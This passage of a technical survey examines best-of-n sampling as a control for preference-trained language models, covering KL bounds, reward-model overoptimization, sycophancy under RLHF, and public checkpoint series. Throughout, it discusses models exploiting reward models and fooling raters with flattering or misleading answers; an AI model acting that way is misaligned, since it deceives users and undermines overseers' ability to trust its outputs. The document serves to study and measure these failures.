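| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 nats |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 nats |
| 1,024 | 99.9% | 5.93 nats |

These figures don't depend on the prompt, the language model or the reward model. Even a reward model that ranked responses in an arbitrary fixed order would give the same figures. For a trained model, researchers have to estimate the KL divergence by sampling responses and comparing their probabilities under that model and the reference model.

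Several earlier papers treated the KL formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. To see why, imagine dividing the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible response. The segments run from the lowest score to the highest, and each is as wide as the response's probability. Sampling once amounts to picking a random point and returning the response whose segment contains it. Best-of-n picks $n$ points and returns the response for the rightmost one, so it returns $y$ with probability

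$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n,$$

where $F(y)$ is the starting model's probability of a response that scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ its probability of one that scores strictly lower. The formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ measures how far the position of the rightmost point is from uniform. But the output reveals only which segment the point fell in, not where in the segment it fell, and discarding information can never increase a KL divergence.

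Beirami and colleagues illustrate the gap with a model that has just two possible responses, a good one and a bad one, with equal odds. Best-of-4 returns the bad response only if all four draws are bad, which has probability 1/16. The actual KL divergence is

$$\tfrac{15}{16}\log\frac{15/16}{1/2} + \tfrac{1}{16}\log\frac{1/16}{1/2} = 0.46 \text{ nats},$$

compared with 0.64 from the formula. As $n$ grows, the actual value never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value increases without limit. The win probability also falls short when responses can tie. If a tie counts as half a win, best-of-4 wins 72% of comparisons in this example instead of 80%.

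The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to come up twice among the $n$ draws. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. With $\delta$ at one in a million, this bound is 0.0005 nats for $n=16$ but about 2.1 nats for $n=1{,}024$, which is too loose to be very useful. The formula should therefore work well for paragraph-length answers and moderate $n$, and badly for tests with single-letter answers. Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimate based on the starting model's probability of the selected response. This estimate never exceeds the formula's value.

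### Why equal KL doesn't mean equal optimization

A reward model only approximates what raters want, and optimizing too hard against it eventually makes responses worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for both PPO and best-of-n. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work in place of raters and called its output the gold score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized SFT checkpoints against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

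With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the change in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b'\log d).$$

The researchers fitted the coefficients separately for each method. They chose the best-of-n curve from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is unreliable close to zero, where its slope is infinite.

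Setting each derivative to zero gives the peaks. Best-of-n peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, where the gain is $a^2/(4b)$. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{a'/b' - 1}$, where the gain is $b'd$. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

The table uses invented coefficients ($a=1$, $b=0.25$, $a'=0.45$, $b'=0.15$) to show how this affects a comparison at equal KL.

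| KL divergence | Gain from best-of-n | Gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 4 nats | 1.00 (peak) | 0.69 |
| 16 nats | 0.00 | 0.97 |

At 4 nats, best-of-n looks better, but reinforcement learning has barely started and doesn't peak until about 55 nats, with a gain of 1.11. At 16 nats, which best-of-n would need about 24 million draws per prompt to reach, best-of-n looks useless because it is far past its peak. Neither comparison measures the two methods at the same stage of optimization.

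Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. Best-of-n stays close to the starting model, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Each PPO step starts from the model that the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence may be unrelated to the reward. If PPO changes a model's wording in ways that the reward model ignores, KL rises but the score doesn't. A small change in the right place can also alter behavior a great deal while adding little KL.

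One of their examples shows overoptimization by selection. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy had 12 million parameters. With $n=10$, best-of-n returned "A sponge". With $n=100$, it returned a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a lower gold score. With $n=30{,}000$, it returned an explanation of potholes, which the gold model scored above the sponge.

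The pothole answer also shows a limit of the whole experiment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup doesn't capture the difference between what labelers choose and what they want, which is where models exploit raters. Their curves can show when a proxy stops predicting the gold model's scores, but not when a convincing mistake would fool a person.

### Ways to choose n

Researchers who match by KL estimate the trained model's divergence from its parent, then choose the $n$ for which $\log n - (n-1)/n$ equals that estimate. This $n$ is easy to calculate, but drawing that many samples is often impossible. For example, matching a PPO model 20 nats from its parent would take about 1.3 billion draws per prompt. Even when the sampling is possible, the share of KL that goes toward raising the reward may be very different for the two methods. The comparison is still useful for asking how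 much each method changes the model overall.

For a study of rater exploitation, the reward model's score is usually a better quantity to match. Researchers increase $n$ until the selected responses have the same average score as the trained model's responses. Best-of-n and PPO both optimize this score directly, and Gao and colleagues found that the relationship between proxy and gold scores was much more similar across the two methods than that between KL and gold scores. Still, PPO at first needed a higher proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, though its gold score later reached a higher peak.

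Responses can still differ when their average scores match. A model trained with PPO can give responses that the starting model almost never would and that the reward model may score wrongly. Best-of-n also selects responses at the same expected reward quantile for every prompt, while PPO may improve responses a lot on some prompts and not at all on others. To compare best-of-n with DPO, which has no separate reward model, researchers would have to fit one to the same preference pairs or rank responses by DPO's implicit reward.

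Another option is to match the win rate against the starting model. If the reward model scores the trained model's response higher than a single draw from the starting model in a share $w$ of comparisons, the matching value is $n = w/(1-w)$, so a 90% win rate corresponds to best-of-9. But a win rate doesn't measure how large each win is, and it hardly changes once $n$ is large. Going from $n=64$ to $n=1{,}024$ adds only 1.4 percentage points, though the KL divergence nearly doubles.

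Researchers can also match on how often people prefer a method's responses, instead of how often the reward model scores them higher. Best-of-n can't win more than $n/(n+1)$ of these comparisons either, as long as raters rank responses consistently. To match InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate against the SFT model, $n$ would have to be at least 3, and probably higher because the reward model doesn't always give its top score to the response people like best. Matching on human approval suits a study of whether one method earns the same approval with more false positives. Such a study can't also use approval as an outcome, because the researchers have made it equal.

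A developer choosing between PPO and best-of-n would naturally compare them at equal compute. PPO uses most of its compute in training, while best-of-n generates and scores $n$ responses to every test question, so the matching $n$ depends on the number of questions. If a PPO run generated 256,000 responses during training, the same number would allow $n=1{,}024$ on a test of 250 questions but only $n=2$ on a test of 128,000 (ignoring the compute for PPO's gradient updates). The model and the reward model are the same in both cases, but best-of-n optimizes more at the larger $n$, so equal compute doesn't imply equal optimization.

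Since every rule leaves something unequal, researchers can report outcomes for a range of $n$ and mark where each rule would place the trained model. This doesn't require a new set of draws for each $n$. Suppose they draw $N$ responses to a question once and sort them from lowest score to highest. The response in position $i$ is the best of a random subset of size $n$ with probability

$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

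Weighting each response's outcome by this probability gives an unbiased estimate for every $n$ up to $N$. Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this kind for their scores. With human raters, this still takes a lot of work, because someone has to judge every response that gets much weight.

### The link with reinforcement learning

Under some conditions, best-of-n and ideal reinforcement learning produce nearly the same responses. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) studied the model with the highest average reward among those within a KL divergence of $\Delta$ from the starting model. They proved that, as responses get longer, best-of-n with $n = e^{\Delta}$ has asymptotically the same average reward as this optimal model and a distribution close to it.

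The proof assumes that the starting model picks each token independently of the tokens before it, and that the reward is a sum of contributions from each token. Real language models and reward models satisfy neither assumption. The KL allowance grows in proportion to response length, so $n$ has to grow exponentially with length. At large $n$, the usual formula gives best-of-n a divergence of about $\Delta - 1$, and this one-nat shortfall is negligible only when $\Delta$ is large. However, the researchers found close agreement in a small example with three possible tokens, ten tokens per response and $n$ of about 3.

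Outside these conditions, best-of-n can fall well short of the optimum. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible responses. Their probabilities are 75%, 20% and 5%, and their rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 raises the average reward from 0.09 to 0.24 at a KL divergence of 0.42 nats, but the best possible model at that divergence would reach 0.32. The probabilities show why:

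| | Lowest reward | Middle reward | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Best-of-4 | 32% | 50% | 19% |
| Best model at the same KL | 47% | 19% | 34% |

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it moves a lot of probability to the middle response even though that response is barely better than the lowest. The optimal model uses the size of the scores and puts nearly all of the extra probability on the one response that is much better. In this example, best-of-n gets close to the optimum only when $n$ is about 50. The paper proposes choosing among the $n$ draws at random, with higher-scoring draws more likely to be chosen. This brings the result closer to the optimum if the choice isn't weighted too strongly toward the top score.

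Even where the equivalence holds, it applies to the exact solution of the reinforcement learning problem, which a PPO run may not reach. It also doesn't show that either method gives people what they want, because both could be optimizing a faulty reward. For this case, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far best-of-n falls short of the best possible true reward. The bound depends on the reward model's errors and on how much probability the starting model gives to high-reward responses, so $n$ alone doesn't determine the outcome.

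### Why the starting model matters

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived what decides whether optimization makes a behavior more or less common. Let $g$ be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise, and let $u$ again be the reward quantile. For a given prompt, best-of-n changes the rate of agreement by

$$n\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\,u^{n-1}\big),$$

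where the covariance is over the starting model's responses. This follows from the density $nu^{n-1}$. The rate after selection is the average of $g \cdot nu^{n-1}$, and $nu^{n-1}$ itself averages 1, so subtracting the original rate leaves $n$ times the covariance. For the exact solution to reinforcement learning with KL weight $\beta$, the change is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

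Agreement increases if agreeing responses are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring responses. If the starting model agrees with probability $p$, each covariance equals $p(1-p)$ times the gap between the average weights of agreeing and correcting responses. So a model that almost never agrees with a false belief will change little unless the gap is very large.

The gap also depends on the starting model, because the reward model scores flattering answers against the corrections that this model writes. Suppose a reward model gives 3 points to a careful correction, 2 to a flattering answer and 1 to a careless correction. Two starting checkpoints both flatter the user half of the time. The first writes careless corrections in 40% of cases and careful ones in 10%, while the second writes careless corrections in 10% and careful ones in 40%.

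| $n$ | Flattery, first checkpoint | Flattery, second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 63% | 13% |
| 16 | 19% | Under 0.1% |

With $n=4$, the same reward model increases flattery in one checkpoint and reduces it in the other, though both started at the same rate. The exact reinforcement learning solution with $\beta=1$ moves the rates in the same directions, to 54% and 31%. A weak SFT checkpoint can therefore make a reward model appear to reward flattery when it mainly gives low scores to that checkpoint's poor corrections.

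In the first checkpoint, the direction also reverses as $n$ increases, because a careful correction seldom appears among four draws but usually appears among sixteen. Shapira and colleagues give a similar example for reinforcement learning, in which weak optimization increases agreement but strong optimization reduces it because rare corrections have very high rewards. Testing a single value of $n$ could therefore give the wrong sign for a trained model that was optimized harder.

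Best-of-n and reinforcement learning can even shift behavior in opposite directions when they use the same checkpoint and reward model. With very weak optimization, the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the difference in average score, whereas the effect of best-of-2 depends on the difference in average rank. Suppose that half of the responses correct the user and score 0. The other half agree with the user, and 90% of these score 1 while the rest score −20. Agreeing responses have a lower average score but usually rank higher, so best-of-2 raises agreement from 50% to 70%, while very weak reinforcement learning slightly lowers it.

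Shapira and colleagues also tested whether best-of-$n$ sampling makes a model more or less sycophantic on factual questions. The user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-$n$ from an instruction-tuned model became more sycophantic as $n$ increased, and on the others it became less so. Averaging over all prompts would partly cancel these opposite changes.

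The agreeing and correcting responses came from a different model, so the method can predict the direction without samples from the exact starting model. However, the researchers had instructed that model to agree or to correct, and a particular checkpoint's natural responses could score differently. If the average scores for a prompt differ only slightly, the predicted direction might then reverse.

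To use best-of-n as a control for a PPO or DPO run, researchers should sample from the checkpoint that the run started from. A base model would produce many rambling responses, so some of the gain would come from choosing coherent ones. The sampling settings also matter. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so all $n$ draws are the same and best-of-n changes nothing.

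## What have comparisons of best-of-n with trained models shown?

Researchers have compared best-of-n with trained models since at least 2021, usually to find out which method gives better answers. Their results are also relevant to exploitation of raters, but the researchers chose $n$, the judges and the starting model to suit each study's purposes, and these choices affect what the comparison can show.

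### Early comparisons of answer quality

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught GPT-3 to answer open-ended questions from Reddit by searching the web and citing passages. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations of people using a text-based browser, then fitted a reward model to about 16,000 human comparisons. They used the same reward model for PPO and for best-of-n from the SFT model, with $n$ of 4, 16 or 64. For the 175-billion-parameter models, people preferred best-of-64 answers to the SFT model's answers 68% of the time, and the PPO model's answers to the SFT model's answers 58% of the time. In log-odds, PPO's gain over the SFT model was a little over 40% of best-of-64's gain.

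A researcher who looked only at the PPO model would have underestimated what the reward model could do. But Nakano and colleagues chose $n$ to use inference compute efficiently, not to match PPO's degree of optimization. They also point out that best-of-64 can visit many more websites and then judge what it found with hindsight. So when a model uses tools, each extra sample can add new information as well as another candidate answer. To isolate the effect of selection, a researcher could fix the cited passages and resample only the answer.

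Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 example responses and trained a reward model on 10,000 comparisons between the SFT model's outputs. They used the reward model for PPO, best-of-n with $n=1{,}024$ and several other methods. PPO raised the SFT model's win rate against OpenAI's text-davinci-003 from 44% to 55% in human judgments, the largest gain from any of the training methods they tried. PPO outperformed expert iteration, which fine-tunes the SFT model to imitate responses that best-of-n selected for new instructions, but the study didn't match how strongly the methods optimized the reward.

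Dubois and colleagues also found that an automatic judge needs to be inconsistent to simulate human feedback realistically. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other (65% against 66%), but its simulated feedback gave qualitatively different results on overoptimization from human feedback. They got closer to the human results by using 13 differently prompted judges and randomly reversing 25% of the training labels. A comparison of best-of-n with PPO that relies on one very consistent automatic judge might therefore misrepresent when either method starts to exploit the reward model.

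### When a better reward helps one method more

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether several reward models are harder to exploit than one. They used Gao and colleagues' design, in which a gold reward model replaces human raters and the proxy reward models are smaller. The starting model was a 1.4-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint, and the gold model came from AlpacaFarm. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters.

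They trained five proxies $r_1, \dots, r_5$ on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. One was the average. Another was the lowest of the five scores. The last was the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_i r_i(x,y) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big[r_i(x,y)\big].$$

Best-of-n showed no overoptimization up to $n = 12{,}500$ when it used the lowest score or the disagreement penalty. It did overoptimize when it used the plain average and the labels were noisy, probably because one proxy that greatly overrates a response can still pull up the average. For PPO, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty only reduced overoptimization, and eliminating it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. PPO with a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

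Changing the reward was thus enough to prevent overoptimization with best-of-n but not with PPO. PPO may have found responses that all five proxies overrate, which is plausible because the proxies shared pretrained weights and training data. PPO's remaining overoptimization could also come simply from optimizing harder. Best-of-n stopped at about 8.4 nats of KL divergence from the SFT model, while some PPO runs passed 150, though Coste and colleagues caution that the two scales aren't comparable, partly because they calculated KL differently for each method.

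### Sycophancy under the Claude 2 preference model

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied best-of-n and reinforcement learning with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. (Anthropic calls it a preference model.) It had learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. The study used three measures:

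- Feedback sycophancy is how much more positive the model's comments on an argument become when the user claims to like it rather than dislike it.
- Answer sycophancy is the change in accuracy on factual questions when the user suggests or doubts an answer.
- Mimicry sycophancy is how often the model repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem without mentioning the real poet.

The best-of-n test used 32 responses to each prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. For each $n$ from 1 to 32, the preference model chose the best of $n$ responses. A second round of selection used a "non-sycophantic" preference model, which was the same model with a short exchange placed before each conversation. In this exchange, the user asks for a truthful answer that ignores the user's opinions or mistakes, and the assistant agrees.

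The ordinary preference model consistently selected more sycophantic responses than the prompted one. Both selected from the same draws, so the difference comes entirely from their scoring. But as $n$ increased, the ordinary model reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy compared with a single draw. A preference model can therefore make the starting model less sycophantic on balance while leaving some sycophancy that a better preference model would remove.

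Sharma and colleagues then measured sycophancy during the reinforcement learning phase of Claude 2 and found that feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose. The model was already somewhat sycophantic when the phase began, so pretraining and SFT had probably contributed. The researchers argue that a preference model that strongly discouraged sycophancy would have removed it. When they repeated the measurement on an older 52-billion-parameter model, trained with a different preference model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose but mimicry showed no clear trend, so only feedback sycophancy increased in both runs.

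Mimicry sycophancy therefore fell under best-of-n and rose under reinforcement learning with the same preference model. The reinforcement learning algorithm may not explain the difference, because the starting models also differed. Best-of-n sampled from Claude 1.3, and optimizing against one reward model can change two starting models in opposite directions. Claude 2 was also trained on its own mix of prompts, whereas best-of-n selected responses to the test prompts. The researchers conclude only that the details of the optimization matter. They cite Kirk and colleagues (2023) as evidence that the choice of algorithm also affects how varied a model's responses are and how well its training generalizes. Settling the question about mimicry would require running best-of-n from the checkpoint where Claude 2's reinforcement learning began.

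### What selection can't reach

In the same paper, Sharma and colleagues also measured how much the starting model limits best-of-n. They collected 266 common misconceptions and prompted the helpful-only Claude 1.3 to argue for each one convincingly. They drew 4,096 responses per misconception and used Claude 2 to judge which responses refuted it. They selected among the responses using the two preference models and an oracle that always picks a refutation if there is one.

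On the hardest misconceptions, best-of-4,096 still agreed with the user in about 75% of cases with the ordinary preference model, compared with about 25% with the oracle. In that 25%, none of the 4,096 responses refuted the misconception, so no reward model could have selected a refutation. In about another 50% of cases, a refutation was available but the preference model selected a response that agreed with the user.

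An oracle like this is useful in any best-of-n control because it separates failures due to the starting model from those due to the reward model. It also shows how rare the missing behavior is. If none of 4,096 independent draws contains a refutation, the model's true rate is very likely below 0.1%. Reinforcement learning could perhaps raise such a rate over many updates, but best-of-n carries nothing over from one prompt to the next.

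### A PPO model from the same checkpoint

Shapira and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison of sycophancy. They ran their best-of-n test on a public SFT checkpoint based on Llama 3 and also tested a public PPO model trained from that checkpoint. The PPO model was more sycophantic than the checkpoint across the full set of prompts.

The paper presents the PPO result as similar to the best-of-n result, but this is hard to judge. Best-of-n had increased sycophancy only on the minority of prompts where agreeing responses scored higher on average, so it could have raised or lowered the overall rate. Best-of-n selected responses with general-purpose public reward models, and the paper doesn't say that the PPO run used any of them. The paper also doesn't compare the two methods at the same degree of optimization. If the overall rates did move in opposite directions, the reason could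 be that the PPO run had a different reward.

### Reading agreement and disagreement

Suppose researchers avoid these problems by using one SFT checkpoint and one reward model, and by choosing $n$ so that the selected responses score as well as the trained model's. Raters then judge wrong answers to the same questions from all three conditions. The false positive rates below are invented to illustrate four possible results.

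| SFT checkpoint | Best-of-n | Trained model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 60% | Selection by reward-model score is enough |
| 40% | 50% | 60% | Selection explains up to about half of the rise |
| 40% | 41% | 60% | Exploration, greater drift or a fault in the training |
| 40% | 60% | 41% | The reward model favors misleading answers, but training didn't exploit this |

If best-of-n fools raters as often as the trained model, the developer should look at the reward model and its data before changing the training algorithm. Equal rates don't prove that PPO and best-of-n fool raters in the same way, so researchers should also check whether raters were fooled on the same questions and by the same kinds of argument.

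If the trained model fools raters but best-of-n doesn't, one possible explanation is exploration. PPO trains the model on its own responses, so it can reinforce a slightly misleading habit and then more misleading versions that the model samples later. Researchers can test this by looking for the habit in several thousand responses sampled from the checkpoint. The probability of a whole response is less informative, because almost any particular paragraph is very improbable.

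The trained model may also have drifted further from the checkpoint, even at the same average score. If an earlier checkpoint from the PPO run has drifted much less and has nearly the same score but doesn't fool raters, the later drift is a likely cause.

The remaining possibility is a fault in the training itself. An example is the fixed choice of letter in Chandna and colleagues' reruns of the reading study. To test whether a reward model encourages such a habit, researchers can swap the letters in otherwise identical responses and score both versions. If the scores don't differ, the habit probably came from something else, such as an unstable run, and it may change or disappear with another random seed.

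When best-of-n misleads raters and the trained model doesn't, the trained model could still develop the problem if a developer trains it for longer on the same reward. The KL penalty may have limited how far training changed the model, or the run may have been too short for the problem to appear. WebGPT's preference results followed a similar pattern, with a larger gain from best-of-n than from PPO.

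### Best-of-n after reinforcement learning

Developers can also apply best-of-n to a model that has already been through reinforcement learning. This can help them decide whether to use best-of-n in deployment, but it doesn't control for the earlier training, because the samples already reflect that training. Nakano and colleagues found no significant benefit from combining the two methods. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that selecting responses with a reward model did little to make released chat models more persuasive.

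One reason may be that training leaves less variety to select from. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Best of N Worlds* on programming problems, using unit tests as the reward instead of human preferences. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with GRPO and measured how often at least one of $k$ programs was correct, which is the success rate of best-of-$k$ with a perfect checker.

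| Model | CodeContests, $k=1$ | CodeContests, $k=128$ | LiveCodeBench, $k=1$ | LiveCodeBench, $k=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 21.1% | 54.1% | 21.1% | 51.0% |
| After, rewarded for the share of tests passed | 25.7% | 51.6% | 26.8% | 49.3% |
| After, rewarded only for passing every test | 9.2% | 22.7% | 11.7% | 23.0% |

With the first reward, training improved single answers but slightly reduced the chance of finding a correct one among 128. The researchers think training made some correct but improbable programs almost impossible to sample, and they found that the trained model's outputs were more confident and less varied. Whether training helped depends on $k$, the number of programs sampled. They propose rewarding the model during training for the best of $k$ programs. This raised the best score among $k$ by up to 3.7 points over other methods.

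The same loss of variety could make a trained model seem safer under best-of-n than it is. If a model flatters the user in nearly every sample, increasing n barely changes how often the selected response is flattering, even if the reward model strongly favors flattery. The SFT checkpoint gives a better test of the reward model because it produces both flattering and frank responses.

### Cost and format

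Best-of-n is practical at moderate $n$ but quickly becomes infeasible as $n$ grows. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on A100 processors to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, even with a small model. At that rate, 64 responses to each of 250 questions would take under an hour. The 1.3 billion responses needed to match a PPO model at 20 nats would take more than 70,000 hours for a single question.

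Best-of-n also keeps the starting model's format. This helps with blinding, since raters can't easily tell a selected response from a single draw by its layout. But it causes a problem if training introduces a format that the starting model hardly ever uses, such as headings and long lists. Approval of the trained model could then rise because of the format, and best-of-n wouldn't reproduce the gain even if the reward model scored that format much higher. Researchers can show raters both models' answers in the same plain layout, though this removes part of what the training changed.

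### The missing human test

None of these comparisons measured a false positive rate. People judged WebGPT's and AlpacaFarm's answers by preference, and Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model. Sharma and colleagues came closest by recording whether crowd workers preferred a truthful correction or a false but persuasive response that best-of-4,096 had selected. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The experiment didn't include single draws or a trained model, so it can't show how much selection or training increased the errors.

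The study by Wen and colleagues would be a natural place to add a best-of-n control. In the reading task, PPO may have gained approval largely by making the SFT checkpoint's arguments coherent. Best-of-n can also favor coherent arguments, without any training. If 40% of the checkpoint's wrong arguments are incoherent, four independently sampled wrong arguments will all be incoherent less than 3% of the time, so a reward model that scores incoherent arguments lower can nearly always pick a coherent one. If best-of-4 raised the false positive rate as much as PPO did, PPO needn't have taught the model any new way to persuade people.

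The programming task allows an even simpler version. All programs that pass the two easiest tests earn the same reward, so best-of-n does not favor any of them over the others. Once $n$ is large enough to find a passing program, drawing more samples has no further effect. The researchers could therefore ask raters to judge the checkpoint's own programs that pass the two easy tests but fail the full set. If raters accept these about as often as the trained model's faulty programs, passing the easy tests is enough to explain the raters' errors. If raters accept the checkpoint's programs much less often, PPO probably changed something else about the programs, such as making the code harder to read.

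## Which released checkpoint series allow these comparisons?

Researchers need both checkpoints to compare a preference-optimized model with its parent, and they also need the reward model for a best-of-n control. Few can afford to train all of these themselves. *Olmo 3* puts the cost of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at about $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors. But several developers publish checkpoints from each training stage, so other researchers only need to pay for testing and perhaps a short extra training run.

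### What each series contains

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, Hugging Face released SmolLM3, and the Swiss AI Initiative released Apertus. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the exact repositories for the Ai2 models, from base model to release, and none of them requires permission to download.

Three older series are useful because their preference labels came from people. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced KTO in a paper of that name and released the Archangel suite of more than 50 models. They applied several preference methods to Pythia and LLaMA base models, using the same human feedback for each. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced OpenAI's early work on summarizing Reddit posts and published their Pythia models. Dubois and colleagues released the models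 from AlpacaFarm, including versions trained on human comparisons.

| Series | Sizes | Public stages | Preference method | Source of labels | Open data and reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | Base, SFT, DPO, RLVR | DPO | AI judge | All training data; a 7B reward model |
| OLMo 3 | 7B, 32B | Base, SFT, DPO, final | DPO | AI judge, or a rule that prefers the stronger model | All training data; no reward model |
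| Tülu 3 | 8B, 70B, 405B | SFT, DPO, RLVR | DPO | AI judge | Data after the base model; an 8B reward model |
| SmolLM3 | 3B | Base, mid-training, SFT, APO, final | APO | AI judge, or a rule that prefers the stronger model | Training data; no reward model |
| Apertus v1 | 8B, 70B | Base, SFT, final | QRPO | Reward model and AI judge | Training data; another developer's public reward model |
| Archangel | 1.4B to 30B | SFT and preference-optimized models | DPO, KTO, offline PPO and others | People, including Reddit votes | Preference data; no reward model |
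| Pythia summarization | 1B, 2.8B, 6.9B | Base, SFT, PPO | PPO | People | Training data; reward models |
| AlpacaFarm | 7B | SFT, PPO and others | PPO and others | People, or AI judges in their place | Data after the base model; reward models |

APO (anchored preference optimization) is a variant of DPO that gives more control over whether the chosen and rejected responses become more or less likely. QRPO (quantile reward policy optimization) trains on a response's reward quantile among the reference policy's own responses, which also determines what best-of-n selects.

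The series also differ in how many checkpoints they offer within a stage. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* measured 134 distinct checkpoints of SmolLM3 and 85 of OLMo 2 1B, but only 4 of Tülu 3 70B beyond its base model. Researchers can use intermediate checkpoints to check whether a behavior appears gradually during a stage or only near the end, when the model may differ greatly from its parent.

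Some smaller releases end with DPO, which makes them simpler to use. Zephyr 7B and Tülu 2 are early examples, both trained on preference pairs judged by AI. A newer example is Olmo Hybrid 7B, whose model card, *Olmo Hybrid Instruct DPO 7B*, lists SFT and DPO checkpoints for the chat version but no RLVR model. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* found no public checkpoints for some of the transitions after pretraining in Apertus and K2-Horizon, an open series with 3.7B and 7B models. Apertus v1.5 ends with DPO, while version 1 ends with QRPO, so results from one version may not apply to the other.

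### Where each model started

Ai2 trained Tülu 3 from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data are not public, so nobody outside Meta can check how much chat-model text the base model had seen. Yang and colleagues had to use another corpus as a proxy for the pretraining data when they compared the training data of each stage. This lack of access doesn't affect a comparison between Tülu 3's SFT and DPO checkpoints, which share the same base, but it makes the base model hard to interpret as a "before" condition.

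OLMo 3's data are open, and its developers published a reasoning version (Think) and an ordinary chat version (Instruct). Instruct was trained from the Think SFT checkpoint, although the model card's table shows each version going from the base model to its own SFT checkpoint. Instruct's SFT checkpoint therefore differs from the base model by two rounds of SFT, the first of which used about 2.3 million examples at the 7B size, most of them with long reasoning traces. This does not affect the comparison between Instruct's SFT and DPO checkpoints.

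The Think SFT checkpoint is a weighted average of two models trained at different learning rates. It's the right parent for the Think DPO model because DPO started from those averaged weights. But no single training run produced it, so a researcher who reruns SFT once shouldn't expect to reproduce it.

Model cards can also be wrong. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 Instruct DPO* lists the Think preference dataset as the training data, while *Olmo 3* describes a separate Instruct dataset, built with multi-turn conversations and measures to keep responses short. The entry may have been copied from the Think model. Someone who relied on the card could audit the wrong 200,000 pairs. Developers can also change a repository after release, so *Answering in the User's Variety* records an identifier for the exact version of every checkpoint it used.

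### What happens after preference optimization

In OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the final model has been through reinforcement learning after DPO. OLMo 2 1B has two rounds of RLVR, with a public checkpoint after each. The reinforcement learning algorithm can also differ between sizes of the same series. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2's developers used PPO for RLVR in smaller models but GRPO for the 32B model.

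*Olmo 3* gives scores that show how much the last training stage matters. The table covers the 32B Instruct model on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for response length, and on a set of mathematics problems.

| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 42.2% | 69.7% | 59.8% |
| MATH accuracy | 74.4% | 86.6% | 93.4% |

DPO raised the win rate by 27.5 points and the mathematics score by 12.2. A researcher who compared the SFT checkpoint with the final model would measure gains of 17.6 and 19.0 points, respectively. Using the final model can therefore understate DPO's effect on approval and overstate its effect on correctness in the same study.

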